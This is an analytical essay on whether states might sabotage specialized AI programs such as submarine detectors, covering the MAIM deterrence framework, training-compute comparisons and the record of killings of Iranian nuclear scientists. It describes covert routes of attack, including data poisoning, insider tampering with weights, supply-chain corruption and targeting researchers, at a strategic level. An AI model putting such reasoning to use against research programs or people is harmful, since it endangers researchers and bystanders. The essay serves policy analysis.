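# Sabotage of Specialized AI Programs Through Researchers, Datasets and Software

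## What is preventive sabotage of an AI program, and what can it be aimed at?

Preventive sabotage of an AI program is damage that a state does to a rival's program before the program yields a capability the state regards as a threat. States have long sabotaged weapons programs this way. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program and the American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and they ask whether AI comes next. Most writing on that question concerns the largest AI projects, whose developers hope to build AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. These projects run in enormous data centers full of expensive chips, so the writing is mostly about data centers and chips.

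A specialized AI program is an effort to build an AI system for one task or field, such as protein design, drone guidance or submarine detection. A rival government can have strong reasons to want even a small program to fail, such as one for submarine detection.

### A system that listens for submarines

In July 2026, during the multinational Rim of the Pacific exercise near Hawaii, two US Navy helicopters dropped buoys with underwater microphones into the sea. The sound went to SensorMAX, an AI system that helps an aircrew work out whether it is hearing a submarine. Its maker, the American arms company Lockheed Martin (2026), says a crew can use it to follow eight buoys at once, twice as many as before. When operators on the ground identified a new sound, they labelled it, retrained the system on it and sent a small update to the helicopter over an encrypted link. The company says each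 round of retraining takes under five minutes, though building the original system surely took far longer. These are a manufacturer's claims about its own product, and the announcement gives no detection rate. Peck (2026) notes in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* that China is also bringing AI into submarine hunting.

Such a system would be a threat because some submarines carry nuclear missiles. A nuclear state keeps part of its arsenal at sea, where an enemy cannot find it, so that no surprise attack can destroy all of it and the state can always retaliate. Britain and France each have four missile submarines. If an opponent learned to find them, neither government could count on being able to strike back.

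In an August 2025 study, engineers at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute described the kind of AI system that a preventive saboteur would fear. It combines readings from sonar buoys and underwater microphones with measurements of water temperature and salinity. In computer simulations, it located the submarine about 95% of the time, according to *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025), a report by the German broadcaster DW.

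Results from a simulation may not hold at sea. RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare*, a 2025 commentary from a London defence institute, points out that the simulated system relied on several layers of linked sensors. China would have to install a great deal of hardware in the water before anything like it worked, which suggests it would work mainly in narrow passages and in seas China already controls. Sanchez (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general study, *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*. Of the technologies that might expose missile submarines, Sanchez finds that only AI processing of passive sonar (listening without sending out a signal) improves detection. Sanchez calls the improvement evolutionary and thinks a real threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

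So the machine is probably much less capable than feared. But a state that sabotages preventively is acting on a forecast, and its defence officials may remember the 95% figure better than the caveats.

### What goes into an AI program

Any AI program, large or small, draws on compute, data, algorithms and code, and people.

Compute is the computing power used to train and run an AI system. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations, or in chips and the time they run. At the largest scale, the chips fill buildings that are visible in satellite photographs.

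Training data are the examples from which the system learns. For a submarine detector, these are recordings of the sea, labeled with the source of each noise. Some kinds of data are free on the internet, but others are very hard to get. RUSI presumes that the Chinese detector would need a lot of data on the sounds of the particular vessels it is meant to find, which navies do not share freely.

An algorithm is the procedure the system uses to learn from the examples, and code is the software that carries out that procedure. Researchers usually install much of their code from shared libraries that thousands of other teams also use.

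The people in an AI program are another possible target. They include the researchers who choose the method, the engineers who make it run, and the easily forgotten specialists who can tell a submarine from a whale and label the recordings accordingly. Part of what they contribute is tacit knowledge, which is know-how gained through practice that documents do not fully record.

All this produces a file of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone who gets the file can copy it like any other.

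Outsiders can control some of these inputs much more easily than others. Algorithms and data are intangible and hard to control, while chips are physical objects whose production and sale a government can track. This contrast comes from the paper that did most to start the current debate, as reported by the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, and it helps explain why strategists look at chips first.

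### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argues that states are already drifting into a situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each deters the others' bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI.

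The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. A state that alone had it might invent weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even undo nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it wouldn't use this advantage against them, and they would also have to worry that it might lose control of its AI and harm everyone. Because either outcome would threaten their survival, they would try to sabotage the project before it finished. The threat of sabotage acts as a deterrent because it gives a government a reason to hold back, or to let inspectors confirm that it is not building superintelligence.

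The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit first, but the resemblance is loose. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that the nuclear version depends on retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on preemption. Rivals disrupt a project because they see it as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. For the same reason, according to the paper, MAIM does not need attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack. The risk of sabotage makes a project less worth investing in even if nobody can prove who the saboteur was.

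*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes MAIM chiefly to deter an "intelligence recursion," in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research with no human involvement and each generation designs the next. A submarine detector is far from doing this. But the paper's appendix also includes expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack among its critical capabilities, and a specialized program could conceivably aim at either. The paper leaves it rather unclear whether the logic of MAIM extends to such programs.

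It arranges the possible attacks as an escalation ladder, which runs from quiet and narrow measures to open and broad ones:

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what a rival's project is doing, including what its scientists are working on.
2. Covert sabotage. Well-placed insiders, or insiders under blackmail, tamper with training data, with model weights or with the factories that make the chips. Hackers quietly degrade the training, so that the finished system performs worse than its developers hoped.
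3. Overt cyberattack. The attacker gives up on secrecy and disables a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. Kinetic attack, meaning an attack by physical force, such as a bomb or missile. Here the target is the data center itself. The authors think that states will probably not need to go this far.
5. Broader hostilities. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

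Climbing slowly gives the other side a chance to back down. It also suits an attacker who does not know whether the milder measures will work and has to try them to find out, as David Abecassis observes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. (Abecassis doubts that MAIM would deter a determined state at all.)

The upper rungs mostly target hardware, but the lower ones already involve people, data and code. The second rung relies on an insider with access, whose target may well be training data. The authors also mention deleting code and data poisoning, which means secretly altering training data so that the resulting system is faulty. They add that training is unpredictable even without interference, which gives an attacker some cover.

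The ladder has no rung for violence against researchers. People appear on it as sources of information and as a means of reaching something else. An attacker may blackmail an employee, which is already a form of coercion, but does so to get at the files. Barnett and Scher sketch a ladder that runs from cyberattacks and model poisoning at the bottom to the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains at the top, and it has no rung for violence against researchers either.

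It is a bit odd that MAIM leaves out attacks on scientists, given the history. Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, political scientists at Georgia Tech, have collected nearly 100 cases from 1944 through 2025 of what they call scientist targeting, which means capturing, threatening, injuring or killing scientists to hold back a weapons program. Hendrycks and Khoja's own real-world parallel to MAIM is the American effort to preempt Iran's nuclear development. They were writing in September 2025, three months after Israel, in its own campaign against the same program, had killed a number of Iranian nuclear scientists. Perhaps MAIM omits such killings on moral grounds, or perhaps because they seemed pointless against a company with thousands of employees and billions of dollars' worth of chips. The second reason would not apply to a team of twenty.

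### Steal, destroy, corrupt, frighten

An attacker who has chosen an input still has to choose what to do to it.

Stealing means copying the data, code or weights. The owner normally still has the original, so theft alone need not slow the program down, and some writers would not count it as sabotage for that reason. But it harms the owner by giving away their lead, and it can show a saboteur where to strike later. Policy proposals tend to treat theft and sabotage together. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field of AI security, describes the lack of an American strategy to deter theft, sabotage and coercion as a significant gap. It calls for a strategy that commits to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if a state steals model weights.

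Destroying a target means putting it out of use, for example by burning down a laboratory or wiping an archive of recordings. The victim generally notices at once. If the victim kept a second copy somewhere else, little is lost.

Corruption leaves the target in place but makes it faulty. Data poisoning corrupts data, while a software supply-chain attack corrupts shared code and so affects everyone who installs it. Unlike destruction, corruption can't be remedied with a spare copy if the victim doesn't know anything is wrong. It largely stops working once someone finds it.

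Researchers, unlike datasets and software, can be intimidated. During the war of June 2025, Israel used social media to warn far more Iranian scientists than it killed, telling them explicitly that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12 Day War* interprets this as an attempt to keep Iran from recovering and from recruiting replacements. Killing a scientist can therefore both remove that person's knowledge and give everyone else in the field a reason to find other work.

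Sabotage can delay an AI program or prevent it from finishing, which is called denial. Abecassis thinks sabotage would probably only delay a large AI project, because developers watch their training runs closely and can return to the last good version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. In the tabletop exercises that the MIRI essay describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects kept going at a slower pace. Abecassis had not yet seen an exercise in which sabotage halted AI development, but granted that the sample was small.

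Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping anyone, because a state that has to protect its project against sabotage diverts money and effort from research, even if no attack ever comes.

Delaying a specialized program can achieve almost as much as denial, depending on how the attacker uses the time. Suppose an attack sets a submarine detector back by three years, and the attacker's navy uses those years to build quieter submarines that the detector cannot detect. The program still finishes, but the attacker has gained nearly everything that denial would have brought. If the attacker's navy does nothing with the time, the attacker has gained only a three-year delay and may have angered its enemy.

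### When there is no great data center to hit

The argument that AI projects are vulnerable depends heavily on their size. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that leading AI development requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to hide easily underground, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also mention lax security at most AI companies, a weakness unrelated to size. Their other points apply much less to a program that runs on a modest number of ordinary chips, though evidence is needed to establish how modest that number would have to be.

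Barnett and Scher write that rivals can probably observe and disrupt AI projects today because training a leading system takes many thousands of advanced chips. But if a dangerous capability needed only a small amount of further training on an existing model, other states might get no early warning and find it very hard to prevent. Later work has hardly addressed this problem. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on strategic competition, still focuses on clusters of data centers, which it compares to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. It says states may run operations to degrade a rival's niche industries where AI is speeding up research, such as quantum technology, biochemistry and materials, but it does not say what those operations would target.

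If hardware matters less, the other inputs do not necessarily become targets. Datasets and research teams don't become easier to sabotage because a data center is no longer worth bombing, and some small programs may be hard to sabotage by any route. Such attacks could also have serious consequences for the state that makes them. A strike on a data center destroys expensive machinery and may incidentally kill people who work there. An attack on a researcher deliberately harms a civilian, possibly in peacetime and over work that may also have medical or commercial uses, and the researcher's government may retaliate in kind.

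## Do specialized AI programs need so little compute that hardware stops being the weak point?

Many specialized AI programs need so little compute that hardware stops being the weak point. The systems that need the least can be trained in an afternoon on a chip sold for video games, and a system that beat a four-time world champion at a board wargame cost less than $8,000 to train. But some specialized systems, mostly in biology, have used hundreds of chips for months, and some programs depend on physical equipment other than chips.

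### What a specialized system takes to train

Flying a drone is one of the less compute-intensive tasks. *HyperDrone* (2026), a paper about a very fast flight simulator, trained a system that turns a small drone to keep a target in front of its camera, and showed it working on a real drone. That is only a small part of what a military drone has to do. The system in *SkyDreamer* (2025) does more, racing a drone through a series of gates with a cheap camera and doing all its computing on board. Neither system needed more than one chip. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) trained a camera-based racing system in 18 hours on a gaming card from 2018.

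Games are a harder test because the system has to plan against an opponent, often one who is hiding information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a system for an online war game in which each side sees only its own land and the squares next to it. The system came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial, and won 189 games to 67 against the player whom the game's community regards as the best ever. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a system for Stratego, a board wargame in which neither player can see what the other's 40 pieces are. Ataraxos played 20 games against the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer and lost one. The US Office of Naval Research helped to fund the work, though the paper covers only board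 and card games. Chess has no hidden information, and *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a system trained to play it on eight gaming cards.

The compute needed to train biology models varies widely. *Large Language Models in Bioinformatics* (2025), a survey, reports that HyenaDNA, a model of DNA sequences, trained in about 80 minutes on a single chip. AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about ten days on Google's own chips. xTrimoPGLM, a very large protein model, took about 150 days on 96 machines, each with eight Nvidia A100 data-center chips.

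The table multiplies the number of chips by the days they ran. One chip-day is one chip running for one day.

| System | Hardware | Training time | Chip-days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, facing a target | 1 RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 4 hours | 0.2 | *HyperDrone* |
| Drone racing | About half of one A100 | 50 hours | 1 | *SkyDreamer* |
| Chess | 8 RTX 4070 SUPER (gaming cards) | 2.5 days | 20 | *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* |
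| Generals.io | 4 GPUs | 7 days | 28 | Straka and colleagues |
| Stratego (Ataraxos) | 16 H100s, then 4 H100s | 7 days, then 4 days | 128 | Sokota and colleagues |
| DNA (Nucleotide Transformer) | 128 A100s | 28 days | 3,600 | *Large Language Models in Bioinformatics* |
| Proteins (xTrimoPGLM) | 768 A100s | 150 days | 115,000 | *Large Language Models in Bioinformatics* |

The chips differ in speed, so the comparison is rough, but "specialized" clearly tells you very little about how much compute a program needs.

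The published figures also leave out the many systems a program trains before the one it keeps. Straka and colleagues' final run took 28 chip-days, but they used another 20 just to find out how much of each batch of practice games the system should learn from. It seems prudent to multiply the published figures by ten. Ataraxos would then take 1,280 chip-days, or 13 chips for about 100 days, which is still within reach of a university department.

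### Beside a frontier general model

Since chips differ, engineers usually count arithmetic operations instead. For the type of network behind most language models and many protein models, they use the approximation

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of pieces of training data the model processes. For each piece of data, every weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training procedure corrects it, which gives the 6.

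*ProtModernBERT* (2026) uses this method to estimate the training compute of ESM2-150M, a protein model with 150 million weights, because its developers never published a figure. The estimate is $9 \times 10^{20}$ operations for training on about a trillion amino acids, the links in a protein chain. A second method gives $10^{21}$. Another protein model, ProtBERT, took $6 \times 10^{21}$.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI computing, is Grok 4's, which used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Newer models have probably used more. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, estimates $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ operations for a 2026 model, "probably Mythos 5" from the company Anthropic.

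To see what this means in hardware, suppose that one chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second. That is about 40% of the advertised peak of an H100, the successor to the A100. A run of $10^{22}$ operations, somewhat larger than ProtBERT's, on ten chips takes

$$\frac{10^{22}}{10 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 29 \text{ days}.$$

A run the size of Grok 4's, on 100,000 chips, takes

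$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{10^{5} \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 1.25 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 145 \text{ days}.$$

The larger run needs 10,000 times as many chips for five times as long. Amazon and Anthropic's data center at New Carlisle, the largest that Epoch AI knows of, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At the same rate, it could finish the smaller run in 36 seconds.

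### Finding, striking and replacing the chips

The New Carlisle data center cost $35 billion and has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI can track sites like it through satellite photographs and building permits. The site's power divided by its number of chips is about 1.6 kilowatts per chip, so ten chips would need about 16 kilowatts. A single rack of AI chips in a modern data center draws more than that, between 30 and 250 kilowatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Satellites will not detect a room with ten chips, so an attacker would have to learn about it some other way.

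Large sites can be hit. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The attacks caused structural damage and cut the power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused more damage. Sites inside the United States or China have some protection, because only a very aggressive enemy would bomb them. But the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* warns that an economy relying on a few dozen huge campuses would still have to plan for sabotage and missiles.

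A room with ten chips is, if anything, easier to wreck than a campus, but the attacker would destroy only about half a million dollars' worth of equipment, based on New Carlisle's average cost of about $50,000 per chip, buildings included. The victim might not have to buy replacements, since a team can rent chips by the hour. The price of under $8,000 for Ataraxos is a rental price. Rebuilding a big site takes much longer. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, says that even small shortages of copper or transformer steel can delay a data center by years.

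Short training runs also leave an attacker little time to strike. Once training ends, the team can copy the weights to another building in minutes, after which bombing the chips no longer removes the system. An attacker has 145 days to hit the larger run in the example, but the drone system in *HyperDrone* trains in four hours, or in 15 hours on a cheaper gaming card.

### A model of strikes on compute

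Destroying chips may achieve less than one would expect, even against frontier AI. In 2026 an analyst modeled how much attacks on compute would delay the United States and China in reaching superintelligence.

The model starts with the amount of "effective" compute needed to train a superintelligent system, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware. If a new method halves the operations needed, each chip counts as two. The model then projects how much hardware each country will have and how quickly research on that hardware will improve the algorithms. It then removes some of the hardware and compares the new date for reaching that amount of compute with the original date. The analyst varied the share destroyed, whether the attacker also hits chip factories, whether the strikes continue, and whether the victim pools its remaining hardware.

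Destroying between 50% and 90% of existing compute made very little difference, because on current trends each year adds more compute than the year before. Attacks on chip production caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long. But they work best early, when there is little evidence that the AI is dangerous, and become much less effective once the country has installed most of the chips it needs. Combining the two kinds of attack made the effect last longer. In the harshest scenario, the attacker destroys 90% of all compute and then 90% of whatever the country adds each month.

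Overall, the analyst estimates a delay of roughly one to five years. An attack in the last year before superintelligence never caused a delay of more than three years. The victim can also make up much of the loss by giving nine-tenths of its surviving chips to its leading company, which nearly cancels the effect of a combined strike on data centers and factories. Even these delays require the attacker to hit several dozen targets, possibly in a country with nuclear weapons.

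These numbers depend on forecasts that could easily be wrong. The model also assumes that the victim will pay to rebuild on its original schedule, but private investors might well avoid buildings that get bombed. Still, the direction of the result seems right. The analyst concludes that states that want an indefinite stalemate would have to switch to targets other than compute or make milder threats work.

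The model's estimate of one to five years is for frontier AI and doesn't apply to a submarine detector, but its reasoning about replacement does, and the result is even worse for the attacker. Losing 90% of a country's chips hurts a frontier project because that project could have used nearly all of them. A country with 100,000 advanced chips that lost 99.9% of them would still have 100, ten times what the smaller run in the example needs.

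Better algorithms help small programs too, sometimes enormously. DeepMind's earlier Stratego system, DeepNash, trained on 1,024 units of Google's chips for two to three months. Sokota and colleagues put the cost at $3 million to $4.5 million, several hundred times that of Ataraxos. DeepNash also lost to Niemeijer, whom Ataraxos beat easily. Most of the saving came from a better training method and a very fast simulator, so in this case a few people's know-how replaced a large amount of hardware.

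### When a general model does the specialized work

All of this assumes that the rival will build a specialized system, which it may not. General models now write software, analyze data and do a growing share of research, so a government that wants new proteins might use one to design them. *Scalable Agentic Reasoning for Designing Biologics Targeting Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025) describes an intermediate stage in which AI agents direct specialized tools for designing protein drugs. If this becomes the normal way to work, every small program will depend on a general model that took $10^{26}$ operations or more to train, and giant data centers will again be a weak point.

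Whether the general model matters as a target depends on who owns it. If the rival trained the model itself, its program is as exposed as any frontier project. If it rents the model from a foreign company, the data center may be in a neutral country, or in the attacker's own, and the attacker's obvious move is to have the rival's account closed. If it downloaded a model whose developer had published the weights, the training run is already over and can't be interrupted. The rival then needs only enough chips to run the model and perhaps to adapt it, which takes far less compute than training it again. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Bioinformatics* (2025) predicts roughly this arrangement in biology, with huge shared models at the center and many smaller, task-specific ones around them.

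General models are also a poor fit for doing some jobs directly. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that beat three human world champions in a race in April 2025. The network that flies it has three layers of 64 artificial neurons and runs on a small onboard processor, sending commands to the motors 500 times a second. A model that needs a rack of chips can't fit on such a drone, and an enemy can jam the radio link to a data center. A general model could still write the code that trains the small network, but the training itself would take little compute.

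General models weaken the case for small programs less than they first seem to, because they make the data center a weak point again mainly for states that train their own frontier models.

### Simulators, sensors and single computing centers

Games and drones may also understate how much compute other specialized programs need. A computer can simulate Stratego perfectly, at millions of moves per second, because the game's rules are written down. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which fast, accurate simulators are possible, and nobody has such a simulator for the sound of a particular submarine in a noisy sea.

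Simulation has limits even in drone racing. Bahnam and colleagues found that it predicted their drone's lap times well but its crashes poorly, because it did not model the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images. The flexible camera mount also shifted after impacts and repairs, so the team had to fly the course again with a safer controller and use the recordings to work out where the camera was pointing. Although training took little compute, the team still needed a drone and a hall to fly it in.

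Other programs need much more hardware. A submarine detector needs microphones in the water, and protein design needs a laboratory to make and test the proteins. Sensor networks and laboratories are expensive and can be slow to rebuild, so hardware may remain the weak point of these programs even if chips are not.

Some specialized programs need many chips. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Bioinformatics* says that training protein models like xTrimoPGLM, which has 100 billion weights, often takes hundreds of high-end chips for weeks or months, so only a few rich laboratories can do it. Even using a large model after it is trained can take more compute than researchers have. *C3P* (2026), a study of how bacteria regulate their genes, left the largest version of the genome model Evo 2 out of a comparison for lack of compute.

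Drug discovery can use even more compute. *Scalable Agentic Reasoning for Designing Biologics Targeting Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* mentions a project that screened 1.6 billion compounds in under a day on 26,000 chips. But most of those chips only added speed, because a computer can check each compound separately. The same job would take about 100 days on 260 chips and almost three years on 26. A rival might consider a delay that long nearly as good as stopping the project.

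The case for striking hardware is therefore strongest against a small state with a single suitable computing center. Five American companies held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which leaves many countries with little. If one of these countries loses its only cluster of several hundred chips, and sanctions keep it from buying or renting more, a large biology program there could stall for a long time. But a program that needs ten chips could probably continue in an office with whatever gaming cards it can find.

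### Where the chips stop mattering

Chips are a poor target when a program can learn from a small dataset or a simulator that takes little compute to run. This is true of much of drone guidance, planning in settings with clear rules, and small protein and DNA models. It is probably also true of the part of a submarine detector that classifies sounds, though navies don't publish their training figures. Large biology models and mass screening are in between, and how vulnerable they are depends mostly on how many spare chips the country has. A state that trains its own frontier model for specialized work is as vulnerable as any other frontier developer.

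A program trained on so few chips that they aren't worth bombing may also have no dataset worth attacking. Ataraxos learned from about 160 million games against itself, so there was no collection of human games to steal or poison. Its code is public, and anyone with a few thousand dollars can repeat the training.

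## What did the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists achieve?

The killings removed some of the people who knew most about building an Iranian nuclear weapon, and they probably made it less likely that such a weapon would work. Nobody has shown how much the killings delayed Iran, because most of the deaths came during air campaigns that also wrecked its nuclear sites. They did not stop Iran from enriching uranium, the process it uses to make material for a bomb, and enrichment grew enormously between the first killings and 2025.

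A government that wants to stop a small AI program but finds no chips or dataset worth attacking may consider targeting the researchers next. Iran is the obvious case to study because no other country has lost as many weapons scientists to attacks in recent decades.

### Six deaths before the 2025 war

Much about the early attacks is still unclear. Tobey (2012), in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets*, gathered the press reports on the attacks of 2007 to 2011 and judged the reports murky, incomplete and in some cases probably wrong. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published Tobey's update of the article in 2020, after the death of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom many regard as the architect of Iran's nuclear weapons program. The United States Institute of Peace's *Timeline* covers another killing, in 2012, and Krzyzaniak (2020), in *Four Ways the Killing of Iran's Nuclear Scientist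 Will Undercut U.S. National Security*, describes the killing of Fakhrizadeh.

| Date | Scientist | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 15, 2007 | Ardeshire Hassanpour, physicist at a uranium conversion plant | Died of gas poisoning, possibly in an industrial accident | Tobey |
| January 12, 2010 | Masoud Ali-Mohammadi, physics professor | A bomb killed him | Tobey |
| November 29, 2010 | Majid Shahriari, nuclear engineer, and Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, nuclear physicist | One bomb killed Shahriari and another wounded Abbasi-Davani | Tobey |
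| July 23, 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad, electrical engineer | Two gunmen shot him | Tobey |
| January 11, 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, supervisor at the Natanz enrichment plant | A bomb killed him and his driver | USIP |
| November 27, 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Shot on the road near Tehran | Krzyzaniak |

Iran has variously blamed Israel, the United States and Britain for the attacks, and all three had denied involvement when Tobey first wrote. Yossi Cohen, a former head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, came closest to confessing in June 2021. In a television program about the campaign against Iran, the interviewer said Cohen had personally approved all of it. Cohen did not claim responsibility for Fakhrizadeh's killing on camera, according to Israel Hayom's *Ex Mossad chief signals Israel behind Iran nuclear attacks* (2021).

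Later writers often state Israel's responsibility without caution. Al Majalla's 2026 analysis, *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*, states as fact that the Mossad killed five scientists between 2010 and 2012, although the dated record for those years contains only four deaths. Israel was very likely responsible for most of the six deaths discussed here, given what it has done openly since. But its responsibility is still an attribution, and Hassanpour's death may not have been a killing at all.

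Sources disagree on how many scientists were killed. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that has long studied Iran's program, counts six killed before June 2025. The political scientists Jordan and Whitlark count ten in Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*. Suspicious deaths may account for part of the gap. In 2022, for example, Iran accused Israel of poisoning two scientists within three days, in circumstances that remain unclear, according to ABC News' *Hamas leader's assassination sheds light on a long history of alleged Israeli attacks in Iran*.

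### Eleven names, or nineteen

In June 2025, Israel stopped keeping its killings of scientists secret. On June 14, the day after its first strikes, the Israeli military announced that it had killed nine senior nuclear scientists and published their names. IDF (2025) calls their deaths a significant blow to Iran's ability to acquire weapons of mass destruction. The count later rose to eleven. According to i24NEWS's *How Israel and U.S. combined secret strikes and diplomacy on Iran*, Israeli intelligence had narrowed a list of 100 key scientists to about a dozen, so Israel seems to have killed nearly everyone on the shortlist.

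The first totals were higher than the eleven deaths on Israel's list. Joshua Zarka, the Israeli ambassador to France, said at least 14 scientists were dead, and in July the Institute for Science and International Security counted 19. The Institute found extensive records on the eleven, all of whom had worked at or with SPND, a defense research organization that Western governments regard as the successor to Iran's old nuclear weapons program.

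The Institute could not link any of the other eight to SPND or to the old program. One was the wife of a man on the Israeli list, and another was an antenna specialist. Majid Tajan Jari, a young AI researcher, died of injuries after a building across from his home exploded, and the Institute does not know whether Israel had targeted him. Accounts conflict over whether another was a 33-year-old AI specialist or a scholar of international relations. There is no sign that Israel was trying to hold back AI research. "Almost 20 scientists" is therefore a count of scientists who died, some of whom may have been bystanders.

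Many of the dead were not scientists, because Israel struck apartment blocks and houses where its targets lived with their families and neighbors. The Jerusalem Post reported that The Washington Post and the investigative group Bellingcat found the strikes on scientists had killed at least 71 civilians. One strike killed ten of them, including a two-month-old baby. A local official counted nine dead and 33 injured in the attack on Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, who headed a group within SPND, according to Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties.

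### Further down the ranks in 2026

Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026. In a statement that day, the IDF claimed to have killed SPND's chairman, Hossein Jabal Amelian, and a former chairman, Reza Mozaffari-Nia (IDF, 2026). In late March or soon after, a strike killed Ali Fouladvand, who headed SPND's research, and eight other people.

Some of the dead were far less prominent. In *Before winding down the war*, Salem and Shalev tried to find out who Mohammad Reza Kia had been, after a funeral in a small northern city. They found a few research papers, an unused social media page and a record of doctoral study in nuclear engineering that ended in 2017. Kia's mother said he died in an attack. An Israeli security source told them that Israel was targeting scientists, libraries, archives, laboratories and "the ranks that could replace them." Salem and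 Shalev write of "countless" dead scientists, but that word doesn't indicate how many died.

### Nearly a hundred cases since 1944

The idea of stopping a nuclear program by targeting its scientists dates from the Second World War. In 1942 Victor Weisskopf and Hans Bethe, two physicists who feared a German bomb, suggested kidnapping Werner Heisenberg, the most famous physicist left in Germany. Over the next two years this became a plan to kill him. In December 1944 the American agent Moe Berg attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich, carrying a pistol and orders to shoot him if the lecture showed that Germany was close to a bomb. Berg heard nothing to indicate this and did not shoot.

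Tobey tells the story at length because historians know much more about it than about recent cases. Several physicists on the American bomb project had studied with Heisenberg, yet they overestimated his role in the German project. Bethe said much later that by 1944 the Americans knew pretty well that not much was going on there. So the United States came close to killing Heisenberg, despite having excellent sources, when his program was making little progress.

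Jordan and Whitlark's collection of nearly 100 cases starts in the same war and includes threats and captures as well as killings. At least four states have targeted scientists from nine national nuclear programs. The United States and Israel are thought to have carried out the most attacks, with Britain and the Soviet Union also involved. Since 1950 the victims have usually worked for Egypt, Iraq or Iran. Some were foreigners. In 1980 the Mossad allegedly bombed the home of an Italian engineer, Mario Fiorelli, as a warning to Europeans who were helping Iraq.

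Jordan and Whitlark conclude that killing nuclear scientists may not work. Removing an expert can delay a program but is unlikely to destroy it, and may make the country want nuclear weapons more. They also note that Israel's attack in June 2025 was unusual. Earlier attackers had mostly killed individuals in secret, whereas Israel killed many scientists at once, announced it immediately, and bombed the program's buildings at the same time.

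A count of cases cannot show whether the tactic works. In a talk described in NDISC's *Targeting the Talent*, when the project had found 48 cases, Whitlark said that 48 killings is not many if the strategy is effective and a lot if it isn't. Tobey says states use the tactic out of desperation, even without knowing whether it works. To a government that expects annihilation, doing something will nearly always look better than doing nothing, even when the intelligence is poor. But this also means that states attack the programs that frighten them most, which tend to be the hardest to stop, so a simple comparison of programs with and without killings would understate how well the tactic works.

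### What the dead scientists knew

The best case for the killings rests on the experience of the eleven scientists. Nine had worked on the Amad Plan, Iran's organized effort to design a nuclear weapon, which officially ended in 2003. Six had expertise in explosives or in detonating them at many points at once, four in the device that starts the chain reaction, and at least three in the computer codes that simulate it. Six had been senior managers at SPND.

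The Institute argues that secrecy had made these people unusually hard to replace. Leaders who fear leaks tell each participant as little as possible, so probably only a few people knew how all the parts of the program fit together. Managers know the most about this. Killing several of them at once also leaves fewer colleagues to pass on that knowledge, whereas the survivors could take over after the isolated attacks of 2010 to 2012.

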